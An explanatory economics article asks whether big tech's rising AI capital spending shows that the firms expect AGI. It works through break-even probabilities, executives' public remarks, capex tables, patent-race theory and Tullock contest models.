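# Winner-take-all payoffs and heavy AI investment at low odds of success

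## What is the argument, and how much is being spent?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle pay for the vast majority of the data centres and chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), these five firms spent $381 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and will spend about twice as much in 2026.

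Some observers infer from these sums that the firms expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expect it soon. They reason that firms would not spend this much on something they thought improbable. AGI means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, including the desk work of accountants, programmers and molecular biologists. Some economists prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

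The argument against this inference is that a small chance of a vast prize can justify vast spending, so heavy spending is weak evidence that the spender thinks success is likely. A drug company may test a compound that it expects to fail, because the rare compound that works pays for the rest. An outsider who knew only the company's laboratory budget could not work out how likely any one compound was to reach patients.

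The argument only removes one reason for thinking that the firms consider AGI likely. It doesn't imply that they consider it unlikely, since a firm that was certain of AGI would also spend heavily. The argument requires that the prize be large enough, that the firm's spending improve its chance of winning, and that the firm have some reason to accept a gamble that will probably fail. The charge of Pascal's Wager, made by the economics writer Noah Smith, concerns this last condition.

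### The quantities in the argument

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets. It includes the servers that Alphabet buys and expects to use for six years, but not the electricity they consume. The biggest spenders are hyperscalers, firms that run data centres on the largest scale.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with one chance in a thousand of paying $2,000 has an expected value of $2. A firm that cares only about expected value would pay $1 for that ticket, even though it would almost certainly get nothing back.

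Three quantities fix the expected value of a bet on AGI:

- *p* is the probability a firm gives to AGI arriving in time for its investment to matter. A board that sees one chance in ten of AGI before its new data centres wear out has a *p* of 0.1.
- *q* is the firm's chance of being the winner, given that AGI arrives. One of five evenly matched rivals has a *q* of 0.2.
- *V*, the prize, is the present value (the worth today) of the profits the winner keeps, after customers, rivals, suppliers and the state have taken their shares. If AGI brought benefits worth $100 trillion and the winner kept a tenth of them, *V* would be $10 trillion.

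The expected prize is *p* × *q* × *V*. With these invented numbers, that is 0.1 × 0.2 × $10 trillion, or $200 billion. If the firm has no chance without spending and is indifferent to risk, it could rationally pay up to $200 billion to enter, even while putting its odds of winning at one in fifty.

An outsider who sees only the $200 billion cannot work out how likely the firm thinks AGI is. A firm with a *p* of 0.5, a *q* of 0.2 and a prize of $2 trillion also arrives at $200 billion. So does a firm that gives AGI one chance in fifty but feels sure of winning the $10 trillion if AGI comes. These two firms' estimates of the chance of AGI differ by a factor of 25.

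Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people believe or want from their choices rather than their words. A man who carries an umbrella shows that he thinks rain is worth guarding against, but not that he thinks it more likely than not, because carrying an umbrella is a small burden compared with getting soaked. Inferring from companies' AI capex that they think AGI is likely ignores the same kind of comparison, between what they spend and what they could gain.

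Wachter and Wachter use the method more carefully. They assume that firms maximise their value and that the last dollar of capex just breaks even, then ask how productive AI would have to become to make the projected spending worthwhile. They estimate that the size of the gain needed is a rise in the AI sector's productivity by a factor of roughly 2.7. Their model also includes a 50% chance, in each of two years, of another jump as large, but they did not infer that probability from the capex data. They chose it to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, and because the scenarios it generates cover the range of industry forecasts.

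### Two kinds of convex payoff

A payoff is convex if it rises more steeply as the outcome improves, so that rare successes account for most of the expected value, as in a lottery. Two different features of a market can give payoffs roughly this shape, and people who argue for heavy AI spending rely on both, often without distinguishing them.

In a *rank payoff*, the reward jumps with position. If every customer wants the best system and the maker can supply copies cheaply, a firm that finishes a month ahead may take the whole market and leave its closest rival with nothing. This is a winner-take-all contest: the first or best competitor gets all or nearly all of the prize, however narrow the lead. (Strictly speaking the payoff is a step, flat for every place but the first.)

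A bet has a *capped loss* when the investor can lose only a fixed amount but can gain without limit. Someone who buys a call option on a share, for example, loses only the price of the option if the share falls, but gains more the higher the share rises. A hyperscaler is in a similar position if it can use unneeded data centres for its search engine, advertising business or cloud customers, because it then loses only part of what it spent if the bet fails.

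A rank payoff and a capped loss can each occur without the other. A start-up that builds single-purpose machines for a race and comes second faces a rank payoff and can lose everything it spent. A cloud company that shares a growing market with four others may have its loss capped well below its outlay and no race to win. A rank payoff gives a firm reason to spend slightly more than its rivals, however much they spend, while a capped loss gives it reason to build early under uncertainty even if it has no rivals.

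### What executives have said

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave a much-quoted defence of the spending on 23 July, during Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked whether the industry was about to build too much. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that if Alphabet did build too much, the infrastructure would have a long useful life and the company could use it elsewhere.

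This is a capped-loss argument, and it contains no probability. In ordinary speech, "risk" covers both how likely a loss is and how large it would be, and Pichai's explanation dealt only with size. A listener could accept all of it and still think overinvestment is the more likely mistake. Pichai also did not mention AGI in that answer. He described an opportunity to improve Search and YouTube and grow the cloud business.

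How much this limits the loss from overbuilding depends on how fast the equipment ages and how much of it there is. Alphabet's capex was $13 billion in the quarter Pichai was discussing. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $51.4 billion, according to the technology analyst Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, and about 65% of the company's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking gear with useful lives of around six years. Search and YouTube could absorb surplus servers much more easily at the 2024 rate of building than at the current rate.

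Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar comparison when the journalist Alex Heath interviewed him for the Access podcast on 18 September 2025 (*Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). He said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk of moving too slowly was higher (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). He gave the example of a firm that plans for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three, which would leave the firm "out of position" on what he expects to be the most important technology in history. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms human intelligence, a higher bar than AGI.

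Edward Chancellor, in a Reuters Breakingviews column that The Sun carried, treated the two executives' remarks as much the same. They agree on which mistake would be worse, but Zuckerberg was worried about being late, which is closer to a rank payoff, and he was talking explicitly about superintelligence. He put no odds on superintelligence either; his sentence began with "if". Still, he contrasted three years with five, rather than five years with never, and he probably wouldn't have done so if he thought superintelligence was remote. The remark is therefore some evidence that *p* is not tiny, and this evidence comes from his words rather than the size of Meta's budget. In the same interview he called a collapse of the AI boom "definitely a possibility". He also acknowledged that Meta's survival does not depend on AI succeeding, while he saw an open question about how long OpenAI and Anthropic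 could keep raising money.

Zuckerberg went further in October 2026 on the podcast Cheeky Pint, hosted by John Collison. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*, reported his account of committing up to $200 billion before anyone could assure him of success. According to the Bulgarian news site Таралеж, in *Зукърбърг призна*, Zuckerberg said he had to be ready to invest "100 or 200 billion dollars" and recalled asking Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, whether the investment would pay off. Wang remembered jokes about hoping it would all turn out well, and both men described warnings from Susan Li, the finance chief, about what failure would cost.

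This statement fits the first half of the argument best of all these, because a chief executive describes spending very large sums without being confident of the result. But the "it" that might not work was Meta's own programme of models and products, so the doubt concerns something closer to *q* than to *p*. Zuckerberg was also looking back from a good week, in which Meta had just released a model that it considers a match for its competitors' systems. *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that he told investors on 21 October that the spending was paying off.

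In other statements from 2026, executives justified the spending by customer demand. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, told a *Fortune* conference on 12 October that a company has to invest ahead of need, since "by the time you need it, it's too late". She pointed to demand for computing that Alphabet cannot yet meet, and said it was illogical to think that a company so short of capacity could not earn a return on more (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). On Amazon's third-quarter call, Andy Jassy described a "once in a lifetime opportunity", by which he meant a cloud division with a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence, recorded none for either Amazon or Google that quarter.

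Pichai's latest remarks are harder to classify. In *Sundar Pichai* (October 2026), he told Kantrowitz that Google's cloud business is giving up short-term revenue so that the company's researchers can have the computing power. A firm serving only today's customers would not do that. One reason he gave was that the best models will be better at developing the next ones, so a lead today helps produce a lead tomorrow. A rank payoff might come about this way. He added that Google is "pretty far" from the end state of that process, in which AI would improve itself. He again gave no probability, and he did not disclose how much revenue Google is giving up, as Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) noted.

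Executives have reasons to emphasize paying customers when they talk to shareholders, whatever they privately think about AGI, which is why many people prefer to look at spending.

### The sums

Wachter and Wachter took their figures in June 2026 from company filings, earnings releases and, for Microsoft's 2026 figure, analysts' compilations. The five firms' capex was roughly flat at $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, and the estimate for 2027 is $1,090 billion. Fitzgerald's tally of the firms' own guidance at the end of October 2026 gives newer figures for four of the five.

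| Firm | 2022 | 2025 | 2026: Wachter and Wachter, June | 2026: Fitzgerald, October | 2027: Wachter and Wachter, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | not counted | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 | 1,090 |

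In January, the four firms' guidance totaled about $640 billion. The June forecast for 2026 was $690 billion excluding Oracle, and by October the four firms' plans were $30–50 billion higher than that. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

The five firms' capital spending rose from 0.6% of American output in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter expect it to reach 2.4% in 2026. They put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the firms report worldwide spending, which is being divided by the output of the United States alone.

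The 2027 figure is less reliable than the others because no firm had issued formal guidance for that year when Wachter and Wachter wrote. They built the estimate from contracts, leases and stated capacity targets. Later company statements and forecasts also point to an increase. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald considers a trillion dollars likely for the four firms together, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the hyperscalers.

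Published totals for the same year can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. For 2026, *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) uses $660–690 billion, based on information up to February, Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives close to $750 billion, and Mint (2026) gives $900 billion. The totals differ partly because the firms kept raising their plans and partly because the sources count different companies and types of spending. Fitzgerald leaves out Oracle. Wachter and Wachter include it but leave out Elon Musk's xAI and specialist data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. Mint includes power as well as chips and buildings, and starts from a larger 2025 total of $450 billion.

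The remaining differences between the figures come from accounting. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the $65 billion shown for Microsoft in 2025 covers the twelve months to June of that year, and some of its apparent jump in 2026 may be due to the difference in reporting periods. Meta (2026) includes principal payments on finance leases, rental contracts that work much like a purchase in instalments. Fitzgerald adds finance leases to Amazon's total too, whereas Wachter and Wachter use the capex line in Amazon's cash-flow statement.

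These totals include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, so none of them measures the money bet on AGI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026, and much of that division's capacity already serves paying customers.

In other respects capex understates what the firms have committed. Meta owns only a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready. At the end of September 2026 Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. The four firms' free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, was $62 billion in the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier, leaving less to cover these commitments.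 In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Business Standard reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares.

There is also a delay between deciding to add computing capacity and having it. Pichai said in October 2026 that Google's current capacity reflects decisions it made in 2024. Some of the beliefs an observer might infer from the data centres now in service are therefore about two years old.

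## How small a chance of success can justify the spending?

Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion on capex in 2026. Imagine a firm that spends that sum purely to win the race to AGI, on equipment with no other use, and that would have no chance of winning otherwise. If it is indifferent to risk, spending an amount *C* pays as long as the expected prize covers it:

*p* × *q* × *V* ≥ *C*

The smallest *p* that justifies the spending is therefore *C* divided by *q* × *V*.

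Suppose the prize is $20 trillion, *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%. The firm then has a 1% chance of winning, and the expected value of the bet is $200 billion, so a budget of $200 billion just breaks even.

The table gives the break-even *p* for other prizes and costs, keeping *q* at one in five.

| Prize (*V*) | *C* = $50 billion | *C* = $200 billion | *C* = $500 billion | *C* = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
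| $1 trillion | 25% | 100% | never pays | never pays |
| $5 trillion | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| $20 trillion | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| $100 trillion | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |

A firm with a one-in-five chance of winning a $1 trillion prize if AGI is achieved would have to be certain of AGI to justify spending $200 billion. A small *p* is enough to justify that spending only if the prize is in the tens of trillions.

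The result also depends on which column a firm belongs in. Alphabet's capex came to 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and one year at that pace may not be enough to win. Five years at $200 billion a year would cost roughly $800 billion in present value, which raises the break-even *p* in the example from 5% to about 20%. A firm that can stop when its prospects fade would pay less on average. If ordinary customers paid for half of the equipment, *C* and the break-even *p* would both halve.

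### A prize ten years away

*V* is a present value, so a distant prize has to be larger to count for as much. If AGI arrives in ten years and is worth $20 trillion to the winner then, the prize is worth $7.7 trillion today at a discount rate of 10% a year. The expected value of the bet drops from $200 billion to $77 billion, and the *p* needed to justify spending $200 billion rises from 5% to 13%. At a discount rate of 5%, it rises only to about 8%. The discount rate should not include the risk that AGI fails to arrive, because *p* already covers that.

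The break-even condition also assumes that the firm can lose no more than *C*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to deploy AGI, and includes a worse outcome. The first to deploy collects the prize, minus any share that goes to the follower, but only if the AGI is aligned (does what its makers intend). A misaligned AGI causes a global catastrophe, which the model counts as a monetary cost. If the firm in the running example gave its AGI a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and counted that as a loss equal to *V*, winning would be worth only 0.8*V* and the break-even *p* would be 6.25%.

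### What the next dollar buys

The break-even condition gives the most a firm could justify spending. It doesn't give the best amount to spend, since a firm that only breaks even has gained nothing. To find the best budget *x*, the firm would maximise

*p* × *q*(*x*) × *V* − *x*

where *q*(*x*) is its chance of winning, given AGI, if it spends *x*. The firm should keep spending as long as each extra dollar adds more than a dollar to the expected prize, and stop where

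*p* × *q*′(*x*) × *V* = 1

Here *q*′(*x*) is how much one more dollar raises the chance of winning. The rule assumes that each dollar raises that chance by less than the one before. If the first few billion dollars don't raise it at all, the firm must also check that the whole project beats staying out. In the running example *p* × *V* is $1 trillion, so another $10 billion is worth spending only if it raises *q* by at least one percentage point.

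Suppose the firm is competing for a $1 trillion prize against four rivals that spend $800 billion between them, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If it spends $200 billion, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and breaks even on average. It would do better to spend $94 billion, which would give it about a 10.6% chance, worth $106 billion, and an expected profit of around $11 billion. This calculation holds the rivals' budgets fixed, although in practice they would respond.

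Suppose two firms both value the prize at $20 trillion. The first is certain that AGI is coming, but thinks spending another $10 billion would raise its chance of winning by only a hundredth of a percentage point, because competitors copy every advance within weeks. That increase is worth $2 billion, so the firm doesn't spend the money. The second firm gives AGI only a 5% chance, but thinks another $10 billion would raise its chance of winning by two percentage points if AGI arrives. That increase is worth $20 billion, so the second firm spends the money even though it is less confident in AGI, and ranking the firms' confidence by their budgets would give the wrong order.

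A firm should still spend more the higher its *p*, for the same prize and the same relationship between money and winning. If its rivals spend $800 billion, its best budget is zero at a *p* of 4%, $94 billion at 5% and $465 billion at 10%.

Economists have studied similar incentives in patent races. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, describes models in which a firm makes the discovery once its accumulated research passes a threshold. When one firm is far enough ahead, it can guarantee a win. The followers might as well drop out, because they know somebody will make the discovery but can't take the lead by spending more. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in other models, past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of discovery. No firm can pull ahead, so they all compete vigorously until one succeeds.

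Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same reasoning to three AI labs. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by 0.083. Impatience and each lab counting only its own share of the danger would explain passing up a reduction of 0.0075, so the contest for the prize has to explain the rest.

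If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model the labs would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. The period would last 69 months instead of 18. The labs would slow partly because they could not gain a lead and partly because publication makes each lab bear the full danger of its own research. The importance of the contest is also partly an assumption of the model. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model illustrates the marginal condition but does not measure how much a lead is worth to real labs.

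Google's experience suggests that *q*′(*x*) is hard to estimate even from inside a firm. In July 2026, Pichai conceded that Google needed to catch up on coding, while the company raised its capex plan again, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (2026). Google might have been further behind without the spending, so this doesn't show that the money was wasted. Its position may also have changed since July, as it has released two new models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon. Carbon launched on 28 October, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

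### When spending makes AGI more likely

So far *p* has been a belief about the world that the firm can't change. But if AGI depends on the scale of computing, building more data centres may itself make AGI more likely to arrive in time. The expected prize is then *p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) × *V*, and the firm should stop spending where

[*p*′(*x*) × *q*(*x*) + *p*(*x*) × *q*′(*x*)] × *V* = 1

The first term is the value of making AGI more likely, and the second is the value of a better chance of winning it.

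Suppose the firm has a one-in-five chance of winning if AGI comes, and spending $200 billion would leave that chance unchanged but raise *p*, the probability of AGI, from 2% to 7%. The expected gain is five percentage points times one in five times $20 trillion, or $200 billion, so the firm breaks even. It could have put the probability of AGI at 2% before committing the money and 7% afterward. Anyone who infers a probability from a budget should therefore say whether it is the probability with or without the spending.

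A firm that raises *p* also benefits its rivals. If *q* is one in five, they get four-fifths of the added chance of winning.

### Profits a firm could lose

A start-up that loses the race loses what it spent, but an established company could also lose its existing business. On the 2024 earnings call where Pichai compared underinvesting with overinvesting, he added that "not investing to be in the front here has a much more significant downside" (NZ Herald, 2024).

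Let *L* be the present value of the existing profits that a rival's win would destroy, and let *V* be what the firm would gain on top of its existing profits if it won. The gap between winning and losing is then *V* + *L*. If a rival would win whenever this firm didn't, and the firm has no chance without spending, the spending pays if

*p* × *q* × (*V* + *L*) ≥ *C*

The marginal condition changes in the same way, to *p* × *q*′(*x*) × (*V* + *L*) = 1.

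Adding an *L* of $2 trillion to the running example lowers the break-even *p* only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5%, but it changes the firm's expected outcome. At a *p* of 5%, a firm that stays out has a 5% chance of losing $2 trillion, so its expected loss is $100 billion. A firm that spends $200 billion has an expected loss of $80 billion, after accounting for its chance of the prize and its remaining risk of defeat. Entering is therefore the better choice, even though the firm would be better off if nobody could build AGI.

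*L* also weakens a firm's incentive to bring AGI closer. In the example, it lowers the value to the firm of each extra percentage point of *p* from $40 billion to $24 billion, because the firm will probably be on the losing side if AGI comes.

Alphabet's search business shows how large *L* could be. Search and related products brought in $63.35 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the company's total, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue overstates *L* because running a search engine costs money. Alphabet's operating income was $40.58 billion, of which $11.12 billion came from cloud computing. That leaves about $29 billion for the quarter, or $118 billion a year, from search, YouTube and everything else. Those profits would be worth about $2 trillion before tax if they grew by 4% a year and were discounted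 at 10%. This is a generous estimate of *L* for search, since a rival might take only part of the business and YouTube might survive.

The $2 trillion Alphabet could lose is a modest addition to a $20 trillion prize, but a rival doesn't need AGI to damage a search engine. An assistant that answers questions better might be enough. If spending lowered Alphabet's chance of losing the $2 trillion by ten percentage points, that reduction would be worth $200 billion to the company, even if its *p* were zero.

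There is little sign of such damage yet. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported 17% growth in search revenue for the second quarter, and growth was still about 12% in the third. Search queries were growing faster than at any time in the past five years, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). These figures don't show whether search is safe, because Alphabet has been spending heavily to protect it.

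### Do established firms have more reason to spend?

Existing profits can also make a firm less eager to innovate. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared a monopolist with an inventor who sells to a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion with its current technology and would earn $150 billion with a much cheaper one. It gains only $50 billion by inventing the cheaper technology, because the new profits replace the old. The outside inventor has no old profits to replace, so it can gain the full $150 billion. Arrow called the monopolist's existing monopoly a "strong disincentive" to innovate. Economists now call this disincentive the replacement effect.

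Google has a small version of this problem. Clubic's *Google avoue gagner moins d'argent avec l'IA* (2026) reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, acknowledged that the company earns less from a query in its AI Mode than from one in classic search. Every user who switches to AI Mode costs Google some revenue, even if no rival gains a customer.

But Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) let a newcomer compete for the patent. In their model, which Gilbert's survey describes, whoever spends the most on research wins for certain, so the race works like an auction. Suppose the incumbent earns $100 billion if it keeps its monopoly. If the newcomer gets in, the incumbent earns $40 billion and the newcomer $30 billion. The newcomer will bid at most $30 billion, while the incumbent will bid up to $60 billion,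 the amount it would lose by letting the newcomer in. The incumbent wins because competition would reduce the industry's total profits, which gives it more to protect than the newcomer has to gain.

The incumbent's advantage disappears if the innovation is drastic, meaning so much better that the old technology no longer limits what the winner can charge. AGI would probably be drastic for many businesses. Suppose it would bring $20 trillion to whoever built it and make ordinary search worthless. A newcomer would gain $20 trillion by winning. Alphabet would gain only $18 trillion, because its own AGI would replace $2 trillion of search profits, but it would lose that $2 trillion if a rival won. The gap between winning and losing is therefore $20 trillion for both. Adding *L* to the full $20 trillion would count the search profits twice.

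If research is uncertain, the incumbent may even have less reason to spend than the newcomer. In the model in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984), spending improves a firm's chances without guaranteeing a win, and the incumbent invests less than the newcomer. The incumbent keeps collecting its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. *Patent Races as Bidding Games*, a chapter of an Oxford doctoral thesis, argues that uncertainty only partly explains why Reinganum's result differs from Gilbert and Newbery's. Gilbert and Newbery in effect let the incumbent commit first, while Reinganum has both firms choose at the same time.

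Other objections to Gilbert and Newbery's result apply to smaller innovations too. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) showed that a newcomer who is better at research always wins if firms can sell patents to each other afterwards. According to the thesis, however, competition authorities would probably block a sale that created a monopoly.

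The thesis also raises a problem that seems more serious for AI. If several patents would each let a newcomer in, the incumbent has to win all of them. With three such patents in the example above, it would have to pay $90 billion to protect $60 billion. A search company faces many possible challengers with different products, and it can't shut them all out by winning one race.

Under these models, therefore, Alphabet has no clear reason to spend more than a start-up on AGI itself. It has a better reason to spend on improvements that would leave much of its search business intact, if those improvements would otherwise help a competitor.

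### A sceptic's 2%

In the essay *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, a Substack writer called Sergey estimated the odds that AGI will make today's investors enough money to justify almost any outlay. He guessed the odds of five conditions and multiplied them together to get about 2%. The last column of the table shows the result if one condition were certain and the other four guesses stayed the same.

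| Condition | Sergey's guess | Overall odds if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
| A company that exists today builds AGI by 2040 | 70% | 2.9% |
| The investor picks the winner from five leading labs | 20% | 10.1% |
| AGI does not cause human extinction | 80% | 2.5% |
| Money still matters afterwards | 90% | 2.2% |
| Investors can keep enough of the value | 20% | 10.1% |

Doubts about AGI have very little effect on Sergey's result. In the break-even condition, his *p* is 70% and his *q* is 20%, and the other three conditions reduce the expected prize. Being sure of AGI would raise the overall odds by less than one percentage point. Being sure of both the winner and the right to keep the value would raise them to about 50%.

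Even with a 2% chance of success, an investor who put in $200 billion would break even on average if success paid $10 trillion. Sergey imagines AGI being worth a quadrillion dollars (a thousand trillion) or more, and accepts that the bet would then have a positive expected value. He is much less sure that anyone should put a large part of their own money into it.

The two guesses of 20% are also the easiest to question. An investor who bought equal stakes in all five labs could be confident of owning part of the winner. Each dollar would buy only a fifth as much of it, so the expected return would be the same as from backing one lab. A lab can't diversify so easily.

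Sergey's guess about whether investors would keep the value allows only for all or nothing. Yet he expects governments to let the winning investors become rich, just not "quadrillion dollars rich". Suppose that in the other 80% of cases investors kept 1% of a quadrillion dollars, or $10 trillion. Given his other guesses, that outcome has about an 8% chance and an expected value of roughly $800 billion, four times the $200 billion bet.

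## How does competition change what each firm spends?

The calculations so far held rivals' budgets fixed, but each firm's best budget depends on what it expects the others to spend. Economists study this with contest models, in which rivals spend money they can't get back to raise their chance of winning a prize.

Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known version in 1980. It works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. The firms compete for *p* × *V*, the prize multiplied by the chance that AGI comes at all. Call this amount the pot. If a firm spends *x* and its rivals spend *Y* between them, its expected profit is

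*p* × *V* × *x* / (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

One more dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)², so the earlier rule for when to stop spending becomes

*p* × *V* × *Y* / (*x* + *Y*)² = 1

If *n* equal firms all follow this rule, they all spend the same amount. *Y* is then (*n* − 1)*x*, and total spending is *nx*. Substituting both gives

*x* = (*n* − 1) / *n*² × *p* × *V*

With a *p* of 5% and a prize of $20 trillion, the pot is $1 trillion. Each of five firms spends 4/25 of it, or $160 billion, for a total of $800 billion. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $200 billion, so its expected gain after spending is $40 billion. The budgets would be the same with a *p* of 50% and a prize of $2 trillion.

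| Number of firms | Each firm spends | All firms spend | Each firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| 3 | $222 billion | $667 billion | $111 billion |
| 5 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion | $900 billion | $10 billion |

With more rivals, each firm spends less, but total spending rises. As a group, the firms gain nothing from most of that total. If all five firms cut their budgets from $160 billion to $16 billion, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning and would save $144 billion. If only one firm made the cut, its chance would fall to about 2.4%, and its expected gain would drop from $40 billion to about $8 billion.

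### When the highest spender always wins

In Tullock's raffle, a firm that spends slightly more than its rivals is only slightly more likely to win. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins, and the losers still pay.

Equal rivals in such an auction can't settle on predictable budgets. If all five planned to spend $160 billion, any of them could take the whole pot by spending a dollar more. The others would then want to outbid that firm or spend nothing. In the equilibrium where all five use the same plan, each chooses its budget at random, and none could do better by changing its plan. Each firm spends $200 billion on average. Half the time it spends less than $62.5 billion, and occasionally it spends close to $1 trillion. Total spending averages $1 trillion, the size of the pot, so no firm expects a profit.

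One way to build a contest between these two is to raise each firm's spending to a power before working out the shares. A power above 1 rewards large budgets more than proportionally. With five equal firms, a power of 1.25 is enough to raise each budget from $160 billion to $200 billion, which makes their combined spending equal to the prize.

Gan covers the same range of cases with a single number that sets how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. At zero, the prize is a lottery in which speed doesn't matter, and at very high values the first lab to arrive is nearly certain to win. In the main calibration, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level.

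AI development resembles the raffle because research is uncertain, so a large budget doesn't guarantee the best model, as Google found with coding. It resembles the all-pay auction to the extent that more computing power predictably improves models and customers all want the best one. But firms in an all-pay auction would hide their budgets and change them erratically, whereas the hyperscalers publish their spending plans and have raised them together. The raffle therefore seems closer, at least for capex. Neither model includes the cap on a hyperscaler's losses.

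### Do rivals' budgets force a firm to spend more?

A common explanation of the AI boom is that each firm has to spend more because the others do. The raffle offers a way to test this. Solving the stopping rule for *x* gives a firm's best reply to its rivals' total:

*x* = √(*p* × *V* × *Y*) − *Y*

With a pot of $1 trillion, the best replies are as follows.

| Rivals spend in total | Best reply |
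|---|---|
| $10 billion | $90 billion |
| $90 billion | $210 billion |
| $250 billion | $250 billion |
| $490 billion | $210 billion |
| $640 billion | $160 billion |
| $810 billion | $90 billion |
| $1 trillion | nothing |

A firm's most profitable level of spending rises with its rivals' total spending until that total reaches a quarter of the prize's value, and then it falls. When rivals spend little, the firm is close to certain of winning, and it gains by spending more to defend that position as they increase their spending. Once the rivals account for most of the spending, an extra dollar adds so little to the firm's chance of winning that it does better to spend less.

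The raffle does not produce an arms race with either five equal firms or two. Five equal firms are well past the peak, because each faces $640 billion of rival spending. If those rivals added another $10 billion, the firm's best reply would be to cut its own budget by nearly $4 billion. Two equal firms are exactly at the peak, so if one increased its spending slightly, the other would not respond.

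A doubtful firm spends less when its rival is confident, rather than matching the rival's spending. Suppose two firms both value the prize at $20 trillion and know each other's views. If both have a *p* of 5%, each spends $250 billion. If one has a *p* of 50% instead, it spends $826 billion and the doubtful firm cuts its spending to $83 billion. In an all-pay auction between the same two firms, the doubtful firm would spend nothing 90% of the time.

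Budgets could still rise together if news raised every firm's estimate of *p* or *V*. In the raffle, doubling the pot doubles every budget. An outsider might think the firms were responding to one another when each was responding to the news.

### Scarce inputs, thresholds and commitments

David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia Capital, argues in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* that rivalry drives firms to escalate their spending. He asks the reader to imagine owning the only AI company in the world and being certain that AI will be as transformational as the internet. He thinks such an owner would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performs and build power plants in the right places before committing to years of construction. They might even have more reason to wait if they expected models to improve quickly, because better chips and larger clusters would make early data centres obsolete.

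Cahn's lone owner has complete confidence in AI and still builds slowly, which supports the view that a firm's spending doesn't reliably show what it believes. But the owner is certain about something on the scale of the internet, which falls short of AGI. Cahn also describes the real firms as competing for a more ordinary prize, the $250 billion cloud market that the large providers already have and want to defend.

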